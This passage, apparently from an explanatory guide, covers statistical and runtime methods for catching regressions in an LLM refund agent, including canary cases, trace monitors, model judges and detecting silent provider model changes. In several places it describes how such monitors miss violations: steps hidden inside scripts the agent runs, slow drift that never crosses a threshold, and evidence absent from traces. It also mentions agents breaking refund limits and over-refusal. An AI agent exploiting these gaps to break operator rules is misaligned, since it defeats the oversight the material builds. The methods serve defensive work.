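Here $\hat d$ is the measured rise and SE is its standard error. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. In the 400-case example, the left side is 3 + 1.645 × 1.05, or about 4.7 points, which exceeds a 2-point margin, so the new scaffold fails the test.

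Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often the two release rules would let through an update that lowers a score by four times the tolerated amount when the measurement is noisy. Releasing whenever no harm is detected lets it through 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

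This protection requires more cases. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number. If the two versions are equally good overall but disagree on a share $p_d$ of cases, an 80% chance of passing takes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

At the example's disagreement rate of 4.5%, a test with a 2-point margin needs about 695 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 2,800. The formula is correct for the shop's one-sided question. Singh applies it to a two-sided test, which also has to rule out a large improvement, and the number of cases it gives then provides only about a 60% chance of passing.

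The margin should depend on how much harm a violation does. Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask for a forbidden refund averaging 140 dollars. Each extra percentage point of violations then costs the shop 1,400 dollars a month. If the shop can accept losing 700 dollars a month, the margin is half a point and the test needs about 11,000 cases. Needing a test that large is a good reason to enforce the refund limit in code instead. For an unfriendly reply, a margin of 5 points may be fine, and about 110 cases would be enough. Over-refusal needs a margin too, since wrongly refusing customers also costs money.

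The acceptable margin also depends on the starting rate. Gringras used a 2-point margin for tests in which about 24% of answers were unsafe to begin with. For a rule that Robin breaks 2% of the time, the same margin would allow violations to double. The 0.8-point drops in two of Gringras's scaffolds were statistically significant but still within the margin, which is possible because a large test can detect a change too small to matter.

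A team that chooses its equivalence margin after seeing the results can always choose one wide enough for the new scaffold to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins chosen this way only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

Often the data won't show whether a regression occurred. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore gives tests a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. The shop can then run more cases or keep the old scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

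### Many rules, many tests

Suppose the shop tests 40 rules separately, each at the 5% level, after an update that changed nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

and the average number of false alarms is two. Kaplan saw exactly that number in practice. In 40 comparisons of a model with itself, two of the 95% intervals excluded zero. A shop can run the same check by comparing its old scaffold with itself.

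There are three usual corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 40 rules needs a p-value below 0.00125.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real changes.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the rules it flags. If that limit is 10%, the $k$-th smallest p-value is compared with $0.10 \times k/40$, and every rule up to the last one that passes gets flagged.

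The first two also work when the tests aren't independent, but they can hide a real regression. If the refund limit were one of 40 rules, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00125. The refund example's rise from 2% to 5%, with a p-value of 0.008, would not count as significant. A sensible compromise is to flag rules using a looser threshold, then retest only the flagged rules on new cases.

Correcting for many tests makes every alarm harder to trigger, which is dangerous if the shop releases whenever it detects no harm. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one group of cases got worse by slightly more than the tolerance. A rule of releasing when no harm was detected let the harmful version through 92.7% of the time with one group, and 99.7% of the time with 32 groups and a Bonferroni correction. A non-inferiority test on every group let it through 2.6% of the time.

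The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of rules when every rule has to pass, since a harmful version must pass the test for the rule it breaks. But harmless versions often fail. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is about 0.01%. Raising the chance of passing all 40 to 80% takes nearly three times as many cases per rule. The shop will probably want to reserve this test for the few rules that matter most.

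Trying many versions of a prompt causes the same problem as testing many rules. If a developer keeps rewording the prompt until the suite passes, one version will eventually pass by luck. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 harmful versions on the same test data, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of versions reduced this to 3.0%. Holding back some cases for a single final test also works.

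Checking after every few runs and stopping at the first significant result also makes false alarms more likely. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test designed for repeated checking. Suppose the shop wants to know whether Robin's violation rate is still 2% or has risen to 5%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 (0.05/0.02) after each violation and by about 0.97 (0.95/0.98) after each clean run. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the rise, the shop stops when the ratio reaches 18, and reports a regression, or when it falls to 0.105, and accepts the scaffold. Four violations in the first 28 runs would be enough to report a regression, and 73 clean runs in a row would be enough to accept the scaffold. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this kind of test needed 78% fewer runs than a test with a fixed number of runs.

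## Detecting regressions in a live system

Some failures can appear only after release, even if the new scaffold passes every test. Suppose a bug affects one session in 500. A test suite of 200 randomly chosen sessions would miss it about two times in three. A suite that never creates the conditions that trigger the bug would always miss it, as happened with Claude Code's idle-session bug.

Companies run several experiments on a product at once. Ten experiments that are each on or off make 1,024 versions of the product, so staff may never use the version that fails. Customers also ask for things that nobody at the shop thought to test.

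The product can also change without a release. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated document can alter an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the application's code. If a colleague rewrites the shop's returns policy, Robin may be reading the new text minutes later without any test having run.

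### Checking the assembled prompt

The assertions from the snapshot tests can also run on live requests. Just before each call to the model, a few lines of code check that the refund limit is in the prompt, in the right place and with the right amount. This takes almost no compute and covers every call. It would have caught the missing persona in the agent called Paul.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a related check that uses a hash, a short code computed from a text, which changes if the text is edited. The company stores a hash of the agent's approved definition and computes it again at the start of each task. This would reveal an unapproved line about making customers happy, which a search for the refund limit would miss. But Paul's scaffold lost the persona mid-session, so a check at the start could have passed, and the shop therefore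 needs both checks.

The scaffold also has to handle failed checks. For Robin, it could hold the request and transfer the customer to a person.

Like snapshot tests, both checks miss text that the provider's servers add later and rules that the model receives but doesn't follow.

### Checking the tool trace

The code that grades refund tests can also check every real refund. Without that check, the shop might get no sign that a refund broke a rule. In the customer-service benchmarks that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) discusses, some tools accept any well-formed call, so a forbidden change goes through without an error message.

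Checking calls one at a time misses some violations. According to *ActPlane* (2026), many policies concern the order of events or where data goes. Two 70-dollar refunds for the same coffee machine could together exceed Robin's limit, although each is below it.

*VIGIL* (2026) tests a monitor that checks a whole trace against written rules. The monitor caught 69 of 72 runs with violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless ones. A model judge missed 24 of the violations, and a tool that permitted only listed actions raised 47 false alarms. The test focuses on the kind of violation the monitor was built to find, so the monitor's advantage may be smaller on other kinds.

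Some evidence is never recorded in the trace. If an agent runs a script, the trace may show the call but none of the steps inside it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases where nothing the agent has read contains the facts needed to judge an action. Robin's trace might contain an approval number but not show whether a manager issued it.

Other problems cause false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 runs in which a monitor raised one. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the action only in free text, which wasn't used to build the monitor's list of permitted recipients. A manager who writes "fine, go ahead" to Robin instead of filling in the approval field would cause the same problem. The other seven false alarms came from unclear policies. In one case, a customer moved five bookings to a cheaper cabin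 with fewer free bags, and the airline's policy didn't say what happened to bags already booked.

The shop should therefore have people read a sample of the alarms and of the refunds that passed. Measuring violations with different code from the code that blocks them, as *NOMOS* (2026) does, also helps, because otherwise one misreading of the policy would affect both. Calls are still hard to judge. In that study, a second reading of 160 calls agreed with the measuring rules only 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the researchers had to check disputed facts, such as flight dates, against the recorded tool results.

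### Canary cases

Trace checks can only find violations when customers give Robin an occasion to commit them. Canary cases create the occasion every day. Suppose the shop sends 200 forbidden refund requests a day from test accounts, connected to a copy of the refund tool that moves no money. Robin normally breaks the limit in 0.1% of them, and the shop raises an alarm if it sees two or more violations in a day. If $v$ is the violation rate and the runs are independent, the chance of an alarm on a given day is

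$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - (1-v)^{200} - 200\,v\,(1-v)^{199}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no violations and of exactly one. If a change raises the rate to 2%, the chance of an alarm on the first full day is 91%. At the normal rate of 0.1%, the daily chance is 1.7%, or about one false alarm every 57 days. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

| Violations needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm on the first day at 2% | Average time between false alarms |
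|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 5.5 days |
| 2 | 91% | 57 days |
| 3 | 76% | 2.4 years |

After an alarm, the shop can run the 200 cases again straight away. If nothing has changed, the chance of a second alarm is 1.7%.

These figures depend heavily on the normal rate, which is hard to measure when it is so low. Even after 1,000 runs without a violation, the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, the two-violation rule would raise a false alarm about every eight days. The runs also have to be nearly independent, so the test can't consist of one complaint about a coffee machine repeated 200 times.

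Smaller rises take longer to detect. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the daily rule would have a 26% chance of triggering on any given day and an 88% chance of triggering within a week. A weekly rule that raises an alarm at five violations would catch the same rise in the first full week 83% of the time, with a false alarm only about once every 16 months. The shop can use the daily rule for sudden failures and the weekly rule for slow ones.

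Canaries find only the failures that their requests and sessions can trigger. A test account that starts a new chat every morning will never show what happens after compaction or a long break, so some canaries should resume an old session. All canaries should also get the same random mix of product experiments as customers. Otherwise the shop could miss a bug that affects customers, a problem Anthropic's staff had when their version of Claude Code partly hid the bug.

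### Releasing to a few customers first

In a gradual rollout, the shop gives the new scaffold to perhaps 5% of customers while the rest keep the old one. If violations, refusals and costs are about the same for both groups, the shop increases the share in steps. Both groups use the product at the same time, so a busy weekend or a change by the provider affects both. The shop should assign customers at random. It should also keep each customer on the same scaffold, because a long session could otherwise use both.

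This method is good at finding large failures that testers didn't think of, but much worse at finding rare ones. If 1,000 customers a month ask for a forbidden refund, a 5% group contains about 50 of them. With a violation rate of 15%, the shop would almost certainly see at least one forbidden refund in the first month, but with a rate of 2%, it would have a 36% chance of seeing none. For a rule like the refund limit, the main benefit is that fewer customers are affected by the failure before someone finds it.

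Some failures also take time to appear. A two-day trial can't test the third week of a conversation that Robin keeps open. Anthropic's promised remedies for Claude Code include longer trial periods and gradual rollouts. Comparing groups might have exposed the idle-session bug through its extra cost.

### Model judges on sampled conversations

A second model can read a sample of real conversations and look for problems that simple code can't recognise, such as an unfriendly reply or help with a question outside Robin's scope. Most conversations are fine, so even if this model is fairly accurate, most of the conversations it flags will be false alarms.

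Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations break a rule, and the judge finds two thirds of them, as the one in the VIGIL test did, but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It then flags about 13 real violations and 49 harmless conversations. Because violations are rare, *Think Before You Act* (2026) drops any checking question that flags more than 10% of a tool's calls, on the grounds that the question probably covers something the policy doesn't require or the judge can't determine.

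A judge that is wrong this often can still detect a change. If it finds a share $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless conversations, the share it flags in total is

$$sv + f(1-v)$$

When the violation rate $v$ rises from 2% to 5%, this total rises from 6.2% to 8.1%, so the shop sees a smaller rise than the real one. The method fails if the new scaffold also changes $f$, for instance by making Robin's replies longer in a way that leads the judge to flag more of them. People therefore need to label some conversations from both versions.

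*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error in a model that checks actions before they happen. The model accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, although the card's balance was too low. It also rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", apparently because it applied the policy's requirement for a "yes" too literally. A judge of Robin's conversations should therefore get the tool trace as well as the chat.

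### Reports from users

Users notice failures that no test or judge covers, but they mostly report the ones that hurt them. The shop can therefore use complaints as a fairly good way to detect over-refusal, but it needs the trace to detect refunds above the limit.

Complaints are more useful when the shop can tell which software the customer was using, so each report should include the session's identifier, the scaffold version and any experiments that were on. If a bug affects only 5% of sessions, the total number of complaints may hardly change even if the number from that group doubles. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix Claude Code's problems because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, so a way to send the whole session is probably more useful than a star rating.

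### Did the provider change the model?

When Robin's violations rise and the shop has changed nothing, the provider may have changed the model or the way it runs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, in which another model takes its place. The model name in the shop's code can stay the same in both cases.

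Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the model behind DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" name changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers in their study offer dated or numbered versions, which the shop should use instead of a general name. But none lets an outsider verify that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. A model's host matters too, since Microsoft's Azure by default adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

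Even a dated model version can run on many different configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code OpenAI returned to identify the configuration. Across 69,600 responses, even the most stable name, a dated one, had 37 different codes, so an alarm based on the code would go off constantly. The different codes don't show that the weights changed, because servers and software also affect the code.

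Statistical tests can detect changes in a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the service in question, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The test found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

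The test is less reliable for subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test rarely detected models stored at lower numerical precision, and that running the same model on different software could produce a false result.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities reveal much more than the token itself, and the method can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 146 dollars for model equality testing.

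Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged none in OpenAI's 19 services, which included a dated GPT-4o version for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 configuration codes. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that most changes of configuration code make little difference to the model's answers.

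Only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the others that needs only the answers. It searches for short inputs where two tokens are almost tied, so that the model gives different first words even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. In 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model. For most of the suspected changes in both studies, nobody outside the provider knows what happened.

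Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They give a model five questions, 50 times each, that ask it to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, and these differences almost always distinguished 16 current models from one another. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But adding a neutral system prompt, or changing a setting slightly, could make an unchanged model fail the test.

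The shop should therefore send such questions directly to the provider, outside Robin's scaffold and always with the same settings. It can collect the reference answers on the day it approves a release. If later answers match these while Robin's canary results get worse, the cause is probably in the shop's own software or documents. If both change, the provider is the more likely source.

These tests can miss a small change, so a clean result doesn't establish that the weights stayed fixed. A positive result may reflect new server software instead of new weights. Because a positive result also doesn't show that Robin follows its rules less well, the next step is to rerun the rule tests.

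Stronger guarantees exist but are rare. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss secure hardware that would sign each answer together with a record of the exact configuration. Providers would have to build this, and it would be expensive.

### Which rules belong in code

All these methods detect violations only after the model has started breaking a rule. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if a company must prevent an action, it needs to enforce the ban outside the prompt, since an instruction only makes the action less likely.

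Code can enforce many rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classified 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks as enforceable by code, often just by validating the arguments of a call. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), researchers selected 823 mandatory rules from software projects, and a model wrote checks for all of them. The researchers deliberately omitted checks for the 166 rules that said what a contributor "should" do. Both figures describe rules about security or programming, whereas a shop's rules would include more about manners.

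Kaptein and colleagues want the checks to consider the agent's whole path, meaning everything it has done so far in the task. They write each policy as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path up to step $i$, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the action breaks policy $j$. For Robin, it could add the proposed refund to earlier ones for the same order and return 1 if the total exceeds 100 dollars without an approval. That would catch the two 70-dollar refunds. If Robin paid one and the shop's telephone assistant paid the other, the function would need the shared record to detect the problem.

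The same method can require approval before any external message, or block an email to an outsider after the agent has read confidential data. An ordinary permission can't do this, because it allows or forbids reading and emailing regardless of what the agent has already done.

The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It reports no experiments, and its authors work at Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. The probabilities aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.7 doesn't yet mean that 70% of such actions are violations. Scores from separate policies also add up quickly. The paper combines them as

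$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the chance that the action breaks at least one policy. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, and the system might block an action that no single policy objects to. Code that the agent writes and runs as one step can also hide a violation, and a slow drift may never push any step over the threshold.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend first running a new policy in a flag-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but lets everything through. The shop could do this for a few weeks and read the flagged refunds before turning the check on.

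Code, however, can't express much of what an operator wants, such as Robin's tone or the edges of its scope. A model can judge these things, but then the rule again depends on a model reading text. Deterministic checks also produce errors, such as the 47 false alarms from the list of permitted actions, and errors like these can hold up a customer's legitimate refund.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different rules in mind. A limit on money is easy to define and expensive to break, so the refund tool should enforce it. Persona rules and most scope rules have to stay in the prompt, and canaries and judges are the best available way to monitor them.

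The refund limit should stay in the prompt too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* notes that an agent that knows the rule can take the right action at once, instead of hitting an error. Without the limit in its prompt, Robin would promise customers refunds that the tool then rejects.

Keeping the rule in both the prompt and the code also gives the shop its best way to detect regressions. The code blocks forbidden refunds but doesn't change how often Robin attempts them, so the number of blocked attempts shows how well the prompt is working. If the shop got 1,000 forbidden requests a month and Robin's violation rate rose from 2% to 15%, blocked attempts would rise from about 20 to 150 a month, and the shop would find out without losing any money.
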